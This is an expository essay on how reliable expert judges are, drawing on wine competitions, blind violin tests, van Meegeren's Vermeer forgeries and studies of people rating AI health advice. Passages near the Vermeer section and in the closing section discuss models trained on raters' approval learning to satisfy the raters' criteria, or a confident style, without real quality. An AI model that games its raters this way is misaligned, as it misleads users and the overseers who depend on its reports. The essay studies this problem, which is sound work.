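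Some apparent inconsistency comes from converting scores into medals. Suppose silver starts at 85 and gold at 90, and a judge's repeat scores have a standard deviation of two points. If a wine deserves 87.5, in the middle of the silver range, three glasses of it will all get the same medal about 49% of the time. If it deserves exactly 90, that falls to about 25%, even though the judge's scores vary just as much. Even the swings from bronze to gold are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look. This judge would produce one about 6% of the time with three glasses of the mid-silver wine, and about a fifth of such judges would do so at least once across four such wines.

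Medal cut-offs explain less of judges' inconsistency if judges choose the medal first and the number afterwards. Bodington cites an analysis of 8,400 scores that found them bunched just below the medal thresholds. A judge who gives a wine 89 may have decided that it doesn't deserve a gold. In that case, a 90 from the same judge an hour later is a real change of mind. The OIV removed bronze medals from its standard in 2024, partly because competitions rarely awarded them. Fewer medals leave fewer thresholds to cross by accident, but they don't make judges more consistent.

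Judging may also be unusually hard at competitions. Wineries presumably enter wines they think could win, so most of the bad wine never reaches the judges. Suppose the standard deviation is six points for the quality of all wines on sale and three points for a judge's noise. The judge's reliability is then 36/45, or 0.8. If the standard deviation of quality among the competition's wines is only three points, the same judge's reliability falls to 9/18, or 0.5. Low reliability at a competition therefore doesn't mean that the judge would have trouble telling a very good wine from a poor one.

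Finally, Bodington notes that a second glass of the same wine can taste different because the judge is tired, the wine has warmed up or been exposed to air, or the previous wine has left a taste behind. A judge who scores the two glasses differently may be accurately reporting two different experiences. In that case the inconsistency is not the judge's fault, but it still matters because the medal is supposed to describe the wine.

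Consistency with one kind of wine may not carry over to another. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, randomly selected members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted one Sauvignon Blanc and one Pinotage, a South African red, three times each, and five other wines of each type once. The researchers expected people who were reliable on the repeated wines to be reliable on the others too. The results largely supported this for Sauvignon Blanc but only minimally for Pinotage. An organizer who tests judges on whites should therefore be cautious about assuming they are equally reliable on reds.

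### Finding faults and ranking good wines

A judge may be good at detecting faults and still be unable to rank ten well-made wines. Faults are the easiest part of wine judging to check, because many have known chemical causes. Cork taint, for example, usually comes from TCA, a compound that can make wine smell musty. If a taster claims to smell TCA, a laboratory can test the wine for it.

Pucilowski explains that a little butteriness, or a little of the flavour produced by the yeast *Brettanomyces*, can make a wine more complex, while too much makes it undrinkable. People also differ in how strong a flavour must be before they notice it. So judges still have to decide whether a compound spoils the wine, even when a laboratory has measured how much of it is present.

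Hume thought a palate should be tested with a mixture of small ingredients rather than strong flavours. A competition could run such a test by adding measured amounts of TCA, the main cause of cork taint, to some glasses of a sound wine, then counting how many tainted glasses each judge approved and how many sound ones each judge rejected. A judge who did well would have shown skill at detecting cork taint, but might be no better than anyone else at deciding which of the untainted wines deserved the gold.

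## Old violins and forged Vermeers

Unlike most judgments of wine, judgments about a violin's age or who painted a picture can be checked against a correct answer, and confident experts have been wrong about both. Violinists could not recognize old Italian violins by playing them, although they may still have been good at choosing a violin. The leading Vermeer scholar of the 1930s had a theory about what Vermeer painted as a young man, and a forger deceived him by painting a picture that fit it.

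### Six violins in a hotel room

Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" made violins in Cremona, Italy, in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Nearly all famous soloists since the early 1800s have played a violin by one of them, and the best now cost millions of dollars. Many violinists believe that new violins can't sound as good. In 1994 the violin researcher A. Langhoff wrote that any musician could tell immediately whether they were playing an antique or modern violin.

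Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, in *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), tested such beliefs at a violin competition in Indianapolis. Claudia Fritz studies musical acoustics, and Joseph Curtin makes violins. The team borrowed two violins by Stradivari and one by Guarneri, worth about $10 million together, and chose three new ones worth about a hundredth as much. Twenty-one experienced violinists wearing welders' goggles played them in a dim hotel room. A dab of scent under each chinrest hid any smell of age. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles and so couldn't give the players hints.

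The players first tried ten pairs of violins, playing each violin for a minute, and said which one in each pair they preferred. Each pair contained an old violin and a new one, though the players didn't know this. Across the nine distinct pairs, they chose the old violin 3.7 times on average, where an even split would be 4.5. Most of the gap came from one unpopular Stradivari, made around 1700.

The tenth pair repeated an earlier one, like the hidden repeats in wine competitions. Only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice both times, about what coin tosses would produce. But players chose the other five violins about equally often, so many pairs may have been close to ties. A player with steady tastes could easily choose differently the second time between two violins they liked about equally.

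The players then had 20 minutes with all six violins to choose one to take home. Thirteen chose a new violin, and eight of those chose the same one. Only one player chose the Stradivari from around 1700, and six named it as their least favourite. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that old violins are obviously better. It doesn't show that violinists in general prefer new ones, because with so few players, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would choose an old violin runs from 18% to 62%.

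Finally, the researchers asked the players where they thought their chosen violin came from. Seven had no idea, three guessed correctly whether it was old or new, and seven guessed wrongly. Ten players guessing at random would get three or fewer right about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence about what players can hear. The guesses may reflect what the players assumed more than what they heard. A player who thought the best violin must be old would be wrong about any new violin they chose.

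Some players were certain and wrong. According to the radio station KSMU (2012), one told Fritz that a violin was "just a bit too new for me" when it was a Stradivari. Another praised a brand new violin for its warm, old Italian sound.

### Ten soloists and a concert hall

Several well-known musicians objected that old violins show their strength in a concert hall, where a Stradivari can sound quiet to its player and still carry to the back row, while a new violin that sounds powerful up close may not. Frank Almond, who plays a Stradivari, wrote on Inside the Arts that he could guarantee completely different results in a concert hall, with a violin maker on hand and some of the participants listening.

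Another critic, the French soloist Hugues Borsarello, offered to help Fritz design a better experiment. In the resulting study, *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), ten renowned soloists each had two 75-minute sessions, one in a rehearsal room and one in a 300-seat hall near Paris. Five of the six old violins were by Stradivari. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, the soloists used their own bows, compared the test violins with their own instruments, and could bring a listener into the hall.

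Six of the ten soloists chose a new violin to replace their own on an imaginary concert tour. Four soloists liked the same new violin best, and three preferred one Stradivari, although four others rejected that Stradivari outright. The soloists later said the test was realistic enough for choosing a tour violin, but not for buying one, according to National Geographic's *Stradivarius Violins Aren’t Better Than New Ones* (2014).

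The soloists also played a series of violins for 30 seconds each and guessed whether each was old or new. They were right about half the time. With 64 definite guesses, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way. This result rules out the immediate recognition that Langhoff described, but some soloists could still have had a slight ability to tell old from new.

### Asking the audience

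Players can't hear their own violin from the back of the hall, so Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) asked listeners to compare violins in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*. Blindfolded soloists played behind a screen that let sound through. In each comparison, the audience heard one violin, then another, then both again, and marked on a line which projected better, meaning which they could hear better at a distance.

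| Experiment | Judges | Violins compared | Preference | Correct guesses about age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | 21 violinists | 3 old, 3 new | 13 chose a new violin | 3 of 10 |
| Paris, soloists | 10 soloists | 6 old, 6 new | 6 chose a new violin | About half |
| Paris, listeners | 55 listeners | 3 old, 3 new | Not asked | 45% |
| New York, listeners | 82 listeners | 3 old, 3 new | New violins | Not asked |

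In both cities, listeners thought the new violins projected better. In Paris, they gave almost identical answers whether or not an orchestra was also playing. In New York, half the listeners judged projection while the other half said which violin they preferred, and then the groups swapped questions. They favoured the new violins by about the same margin on both questions.

Seven soloists played their own violins for the age-guessing test, so unfamiliar instruments could not explain the result. Thirty-nine listeners guessed the age of all seven violins and were right 45% of the time. But about 84% of the audience thought the first violin, which was old, was new, and 76% thought the second, which was new, was old. Such lopsided mistakes suggest that the listeners heard a real difference but misinterpreted it. With only seven violins, the overall score also depends heavily on these two.

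### Loudness, memory and the choice of violins

Su, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, question all live tests of this kind. Listeners quickly forget a tone, and a violin can seem better just because it is louder. They cite a blind test in which listeners could switch freely between recordings and preferred Stradivari's violins.

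Repeating short excerpts in Paris and New York made memory less of a problem, and the soloists could switch freely between violins when choosing a favourite. Only in the 30-second guessing test did they have nothing to compare. Loudness is a more serious problem for judging which violin has the more beautiful tone, but being easy to hear is part of what makes a violin good for a soloist playing with an orchestra.

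*A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins* (Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci, 2022) describes a test in which seventy violin makers and students in Cremona heard a violinist play part of a scale on one violin, then on another six or seven seconds later. Recordings confirmed that the violins were about equally loud. Of the 55 most reliable listeners, 43 gave their highest score for pleasantness to the same Stradivari. But they heard little difference between a second Stradivari, also worth millions, and a violin from 1917 worth about €100,000. The listeners clearly liked one particular Stradivari, but the test didn't show that they liked Stradivari's violins in general.

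Rozzi and colleagues think asking people to hear whether a violin is old makes no more sense than asking them to feel whether a piece of cloth is old. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to find the best violin. But violinists had said they could hear the difference, so it was reasonable to check.

The choice of violins is a better objection. In Indianapolis, the researchers picked the most impressive new violins from a larger group but had to take whatever old ones owners would lend. They could not adjust the old violins or even change their strings. In Paris, they could choose among old violins too, and a preliminary blind test reduced each group to six. In New York, they chose the best new violins from 15 but used the only three Stradivaris they could get. The large preference for new violins in New York is therefore poor evidence about Stradivari's best work.

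Curtin and Fritz, in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins*, ask how anyone would know which old violins were better. If critics choose them by reputation, they assume what the experiment is meant to test. A blind contest among many old violins would avoid that assumption, but few owners would lend an instrument worth millions to strangers who would play it wearing goggles.

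Players also say that an old violin takes months or years to master. The violin journalist Laurie Niles makes this point in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014), and adds that the soloists were tired from a long session when they had to guess the violins' ages. Curtin and Fritz reply that a player may work harder at a violin they expect to be great. The two players in Indianapolis who owned a Stradivari or a Guarneri had plenty of experience with old violins, and both chose a new one. Still, nobody has tested whether players would come to prefer the old violins after a year. A researcher would have to disguise the violins and lend them out for that long.

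### What violinists can still judge

Violinists may still be able to judge violins. After playing each pair, the soloists in New York agreed with the audience almost 90% of the time about which violin was better to listen to. They would probably have agreed much less often if either group had been choosing at random.

The soloists were less good at judging projection while playing, and agreed with the audience about 70% of the time in Paris. Those who chose the most popular Stradivari tended to rate its projection higher than its loudness, in line with the traditional belief about old violins. But listeners found that it projected less well than the best new violins. These soloists may have known which violin they liked but misjudged how it sounded from the seats.

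Violinists also differ in what they like. In *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation* (Wollman, Fritz and colleagues, 2014), 20 violinists evaluated five violins and did not agree on the best one. They agreed more about which qualities mattered, such as a rich sound, than about which violins had them. A violinist's rating of a violin's quality was also a poor guide to whether that violinist preferred it to the others. A soloist's blind choice is therefore good evidence of what suits that soloist, but weaker evidence of what would suit someone else. A player's explanation that a violin sounds good because it is old deserves little weight.

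### A Vermeer for Abraham Bredius

Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work critics had dismissed, set out to fool the experts on Johannes Vermeer, whereas nobody made the old violins to fool the people who tested them.

Vermeer died in 1675 and left only a few dozen paintings, most of them quiet scenes of people indoors. Scholars knew of one early biblical painting, which was larger and looked quite different. Some, including Abraham Bredius, a former museum director and authority on Dutch painting, suspected that Vermeer had painted other religious pictures in his youth, under the influence of the Italian painter Caravaggio, and that these were missing.

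In 1936 and 1937, van Meegeren painted one, *The Supper at Emmaus*, which shows two disciples recognizing the risen Christ as he blesses their bread. He borrowed from Caravaggio's composition of the same subject. He also added familiar details from Vermeer's later work, such as a white jug and tiny dots of light on the bread, so that the picture seemed to connect Vermeer's early and later periods.

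Van Meegeren also had to make the materials pass as old. He scraped most of the paint off a seventeenth-century canvas and used pigments available to Vermeer. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, so experts could expose a recent painting by rubbing it with alcohol, which softens fresh paint. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with a synthetic resin related to Bakelite and baked the picture, which made the paint hard enough to resist the alcohol. He then rolled the canvas to crack the paint and rubbed ink into the cracks to imitate centuries of dirt.

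In 1937 a lawyer took the picture to Bredius, who was 82 and living in Monaco. Bredius wrote in *The Burlington Magazine*, a leading art journal, that he was inclined to call it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". A Dutch society that helps museums buy art paid more than 500,000 guilders for it, with help from private donors, and gave it to the Boijmans Museum in Rotterdam. An agent for the art dealer Joseph Duveen had seen the picture in Paris and reported that it was a rotten fake, but this opinion was private and did not stop the sale.

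### Confession and chemistry

Van Meegeren later sold more forged Vermeers, one of which ended up with the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war, Dutch investigators traced that sale to van Meegeren and arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. In July 1945, after weeks in custody, he confessed that he had painted both Göring's picture and *The Supper at Emmaus*.

Van Meegeren had an obvious motive to lie, because forgery was a much less serious crime than collaboration. To support his story, he painted another "Vermeer" under guard. This showed that he could imitate the style, but not that he had painted the Rotterdam picture. Better evidence came from a commission led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, which found a synthetic resin in the paint. Nobody had made such a resin before the twentieth century. A court convicted van Meegeren of forgery and fraud in November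 1947.

Even then, the Belgian art expert Jean Decoen insisted that *The Supper at Emmaus* was a real Vermeer. In the late 1960s, the American chemist Bernard Keisch tested the painting in a way that van Meegeren could not have prepared for. White lead, a common pigment, contains traces of radioactive lead-210 and of radium, which slowly decays into more lead-210. Refining the ore removes most of the radium, but the lead-210 stays in the lead. The surplus lead-210 then halves about every 22 years, until the pigment contains only as much as the remaining radium can replace.

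After 300 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the surplus lead-210 would remain, and the lead-210 and radium would be about equally radioactive. In *The Supper at Emmaus*, the lead-210 was about ten times as radioactive as the radium. If the paint were 300 years old, the white lead would have had to start out impossibly radioactive, so the paint had to be modern.

### Passing the test without the quality

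Bredius's criteria were reasonable, because an old canvas, hard paint, the right pigments and a style that fits an artist's development are all more common in genuine pictures than in ordinary fakes. But these features are evidence of authenticity only as long as forgers can't reproduce them deliberately.

Suppose that 90% of genuine Vermeers would pass an expert's checks and only 5% of ordinary fakes would. Passing then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 90/5, or 18. If a forger learns the checks and his fakes pass 90% of the time, the factor for his pictures is 90/90, or 1, so passing doesn't change the odds. The expert is as skilled as before, and the checks still work on everyone else's fakes.

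Expertise can even help a forger, because a scholar who publishes a theory shows what evidence he would welcome. A large, unfamiliar religious picture filled a gap for Bredius, while someone who had never wondered about Vermeer's youth would have had no special reason to welcome it. Training a model on raters' approval can similarly teach it to meet their criteria without the quality those criteria are meant to measure, even if nobody intends to deceive.

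Van Meegeren's confession and chemical analysis exposed him because neither depended on whether the picture looked like a Vermeer. A judge who expects people to aim at known criteria needs some checks that they don't know about or can't easily satisfy. Keisch's test was especially hard to cheat because it didn't exist when van Meegeren painted the picture.

### Goodman on perfect fakes

Once people knew which pictures van Meegeren had painted, they wondered how anyone had taken them for Vermeers. The faces have heavy eyelids and hollow cheeks, and look more like one another than like any face by Vermeer. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used this change in how people saw the pictures to answer the question of how it can matter aesthetically which picture is the original and which is a perfect copy if nobody can tell them apart by looking.

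Goodman imagines having Rembrandt's painting *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he can't tell them apart by looking, though he knows from other evidence which is the original. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. I cannot now see any difference between the two pictures.
2. What I can see depends partly on training, so I may learn to see differences that I miss today.
3. By merely looking, I can't establish that neither I nor anyone else will ever see a difference.
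4. Knowing that one picture is a forgery gives me evidence that there may be a difference I could learn to see.
5. That knowledge also changes how I should look at the pictures now, because I can study them to train my eye.
6. The fact that one is a forgery therefore makes an aesthetic difference to me now, before I can see any difference.

Goodman claims only that an original and its copy can differ in ways that matter aesthetically. He does not conclude that the original must be better, since a great painter could copy a mediocre picture and improve it.

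Van Meegeren's forgeries show how people can learn to see a difference between real and forged paintings, although they were not copies of particular Vermeers. Goodman points out that even a reasonably informed amateur could later tell them from real Vermeers. He attributes this partly to the examples people had to learn from. Once experts accepted *The Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, they used it to help judge other possible Vermeers, so van Meegeren's next forgery looked more convincing because it resembled his last one. After experts removed the forgeries from the accepted Vermeers and grouped them together, they could see features that the forgeries shared and the real Vermeers lacked.

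The main reply is that a difference I may learn to see next year doesn't change what I see today. If I do learn to see it, the two pictures will differ aesthetically for me then. If nobody ever does, the possibility never mattered aesthetically. Alfred Lessing had already argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that *The Supper at Emmaus* was no less beautiful after people discovered who had painted it. He thought it lacked originality, because van Meegeren was only repeating a way of painting that Vermeer had achieved in the seventeenth century.

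The reply seriously challenges the last two steps of Goodman's argument, but not the first four. Those four are enough to show that being unable to tell two things apart doesn't prove they are the same, whatever we think about beauty. Bredius could not see what was wrong with van Meegeren's picture, but many people who knew much less later could.

Likewise, the soloists' failure does not prove that old violins have no distinctive sound. Researchers could let violinists practise on old and new violins, tell them the age after each guess, and then test them on violins they had never played. If the violinists still did no better than chance, Goodman could say that they might learn with more practice. Each failed test would make that less likely, though none could rule it out.

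## The public, physicians and psychiatrists judging AI health advice

Some health advice, such as the dose of a drug, is plainly right or wrong. Other advice depends on how best to help a frightened person, and clinicians who agree on the medical facts can disagree about that.

### What members of the public accepted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested whether the public could tell good AI health advice from bad. Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes the experiments in detail. The researchers took 150 questions, with doctors' replies, from the online health service HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then voted yes, maybe or no on whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy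 and 44% as low. Three "maybe" votes were enough to put an answer in the low group, so some of those answers were doubtful rather than wrong.

Each experiment had about 100 participants, who each judged ten answers from a pool of 30 replies from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50–53% of the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, other participants imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing their source.

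| Judgment | Doctors' replies | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly lower than the high-accuracy ones, but still called 87% of them valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy answers. If we treat all the low-accuracy answers as unsound, the false positive rate is 87%, and a participant's approval multiplies the odds that an AI answer is accurate by only 95/87, or about 1.09. For a GPT-3 answer, approval would raise the chance that it is accurate from 56% to 58%.

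One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3's answer was that it might, but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is to drain it. A reader who didn't already know this couldn't tell from the wording of GPT-3's answer that it was wrong.

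The comparison with doctors is less informative because participants found the doctors' HealthTap replies harder to understand, which may explain much of their preference for the AI. One reply began by repeating the patient's question. The physicians who rated GPT-3's accuracy also knew that they were rating an AI. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than they were rated.

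The participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. But they had no real illness, and they tended to say they would look for more information. Real patients might be more careful, or less careful because they are worried.

A newer study, *But it sounded confident*, is more encouraging. Its participants generally trusted accurate chatbot advice and often recognized inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers varied. Tone made little difference, but this was a weak test because participants tended to find the chatbot confident even when its advice was worded tentatively. Disclaimers did not reliably make people want a second opinion. How many errors the public catches probably depends a lot on how obvious the errors are.

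Better models may make fewer obvious errors for people to catch. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians clearly separated the models and rated GPT-5 the most accurate and complete, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The two groups rated different qualities, with physicians scoring qualities such as accuracy and lay people scoring trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding. But lay people tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

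### How far physicians agree

Physicians know more than the public, but a wrong answer can persuade them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. Sometimes, however, the model gave wrong advice to a physician who had been right without it. In these cases, physicians resisted the advice 92% of the time when they thought the model's citation did not support it, but only 35% of the time when they thought it did. The citation may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found the advice convincing may have judged its citation more generously.

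Physicians also disagree with each other. To check the grading in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI health advice, physicians read conversations and decided whether the AI's response met a single criterion, such as asking for missing information or referring emergencies. OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with each other 55–75% of the time, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

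Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That implies more agreement than OpenAI's range, which was probably calculated with a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. But physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. If every case had two graders, as nearly all did, kappa would be about 0.36.

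Differences in how harshly physicians graded explain little of the disagreement. They accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% when it had neither problem. They also split on only 13% of cases when the medical evidence was uncertain, because physicians can still agree that nobody knows the answer and that a good response should say so.

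Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the remaining variation could reflect firm differences of opinion or inconsistent grading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had earlier diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

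Physicians seem to agree more when they judge only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged the correctness of AI answers with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Mental health advice is harder to judge, because no laboratory result can show that a reply to a distressed person was good. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and collected a response to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, making 360 responses in all. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how directly the user described it. In one, a user has worsening hangovers, trouble at work and a wife who wants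 them to drink less.

Three certified psychiatrists scored every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They used a shared rubric that described each score in words. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so at most 30% of the variation in scores on any factor came from differences between the responses.

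| Factor | Intraclass correlation | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
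| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues say that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of all three by an average of 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Responses about hallucinations were as disputed as those about suicide by this measure, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, so the psychiatrists disagreed about every kind of problem, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones.

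The correlations also make the disagreement look larger than it was in points. Most responses scored fairly well, and *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that measures of agreement fall when responses differ little in quality. Psychiatrists A and C still gave identical scores a third of the time.

### Three ideas of good advice

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

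- Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of every response whether it could hurt someone. A response that avoided harm usually scored well, even if it did little else.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A response can be perfectly safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again.
- Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances. A chatbot doesn't know how isolated a user is or what care they can get, and advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

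The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the AI's limits and when to see a professional. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, and C gave 92% of the responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

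Psychiatrist A thought the response had handled its limits well and gave it a 4 for boundaries, while C thought it had failed to state them and gave it a 2. The average is 3, which in the rubric means that the response had a partial disclaimer but was still slightly too directive. A model trained on that average would learn from an assessment that neither psychiatrist made.

Averaging can also produce a winner that is nobody's first choice. Suppose A, B and C each have a different favourite response, which they score 5 and the other two score 2. Each favourite averages 3, so a fourth response that all three score 4 would win. That may be a sensible compromise. Committees often make such compromises knowingly, but a developer who sees only the averages may think the experts agreed it was the best response.

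### Principle or error?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not have resolved the disagreement. The scores for boundaries are their best evidence. Psychiatrist C described a clear rule and the scores fit it closely, which careless rating would not produce.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They say that C considered the responses both the most harmful and the least adequate, and take this as a sign of a coherent outlook. But a 5 on the harm scales meant no harm, so C's high scores meant that C considered the responses the safest. If C had read the scale backwards, an average of 4.73 would mean that C thought nearly every response was likely to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe. C could still have held a coherent view that the responses were harmless but not much use.

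Boundaries also had a negative Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement. The researchers take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is much stricter than the others on every response, so C's almost constant score of 2 could produce it without any such reversal.

A finer rubric might have removed some of the disagreement. For boundaries, a score of 2 meant that a response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. The rubric had no obvious score for a response that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep. The psychiatrists could instead answer separate questions about whether the response included a statement that it came from an AI, whether it recommended professional help and whether it should have done either. They would almost certainly agree about the first two,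 so any disagreement of principle would show up in the third.

More detail doesn't guarantee agreement, however. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 detailed decisions about AI responses and found substantial but uneven agreement. The physicians often disagreed about plausible responses that left something important unstated, such as when to seek emergency care. Rubric writers can't easily specify in advance how much a response may leave to the reader.

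The psychiatrists also lacked information they would normally have. A clinician can see a patient's posture, ask questions and look up their history, but these raters saw only one message and one reply. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine the patient and might imagine a different one. Two psychiatrists could therefore give different scores while agreeing completely about how to treat each imagined patient. Physicians in HealthBench also disagreed more when information was missing. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a short history to each message and seeing whether the scores converged.

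Each outlook was represented by only one psychiatrist, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the person. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so their consistency is unknown. They explained their approach after scoring, and people may then give reasons that did not guide them at the time. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model imitate the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their background, rather than their background alone, made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. Experts' accounts of how they judge may therefore be incomplete, although C's account of boundaries matched the scores well.

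Finally, some disagreements that seem to be about principle may be about facts. B thinks a cold response drives people away, and C thinks users need an explicit reminder that they are talking to an AI. A trial could randomly give users different responses and measure how many sought help and how many mistook the chatbot for a professional. The disagreement would be about effects if C dropped the demand for a disclaimer after learning that it made people less likely to seek help, and about values if C still wanted one because people have a right to know what they are talking to.

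The claim of principle is therefore convincing for boundaries, at least between A and C. For the other factors, the study shows that these psychiatrists scored differently, but not how much of the difference would remain if they had a clearer rubric, more information or evidence about what happens to users.

### What to do when experts disagree

When experts disagree because the task is hard, more information about the patient, more time or a colleague with the right specialty should help. Researchers can also follow up to find out which advice worked, and combining several independent opinions can reduce random mistakes. Even then, suicide risk may remain difficult to judge. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, and a psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply never learns what the user did next.

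When experts disagree about what good advice is, adding more of them makes the average rating more precise but not more correct. The average depends on who is on the panel. If experts who share A's approach rate a response 4 and those who share C's rate it 2, a panel with two like A and one like C will average 3.3, while a panel with one like A and two like C will average 2.7.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate responses, and keeping the ratings separate instead of merging them into one score. A developer can then openly choose an approach and explain why. A crisis line, for example, might give more weight to clinicians who put safety first. The choice is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be idly curious or in immediate danger. The researchers suggest more cautious behaviour or human review when experts strongly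 disagree about a kind of response.

Psychiatrists need not be the only people who choose how strict a chatbot's disclaimers should be. Strict disclaimers may put off people who have nowhere else to turn, while loose ones may lead others to rely on a chatbot as if it were a therapist. Clinicians can help estimate how often each happens, but patients and their families also have a stake in deciding which risk is worse.

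## What happens when models are trained on raters' approval

If a developer trained a chatbot on psychiatrist C's scores for boundaries, the chatbot would soon remind every user that it was an AI, and the developer would notice at once. A model can also learn habits that raters reward without realizing it, such as a confident, well-organized style, which makes wrong answers harder to spot.

### Style and hidden errors

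In early 2023, several groups trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text, including conversations ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

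The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. In cases where ChatGPT wrote a list, the model also wrote one 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged its tone authoritative 57% of the time before training and 98% afterwards. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine learning method improved on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a neat list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

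Nobody had trained these models on ratings, so the experiment shows only that style can win approval without much knowledge. It also doesn't prove that the workers misjudged the answers they saw, because the workers' prompts differed from the questions in the Natural Questions test, and many of those prompts may have required little knowledge.

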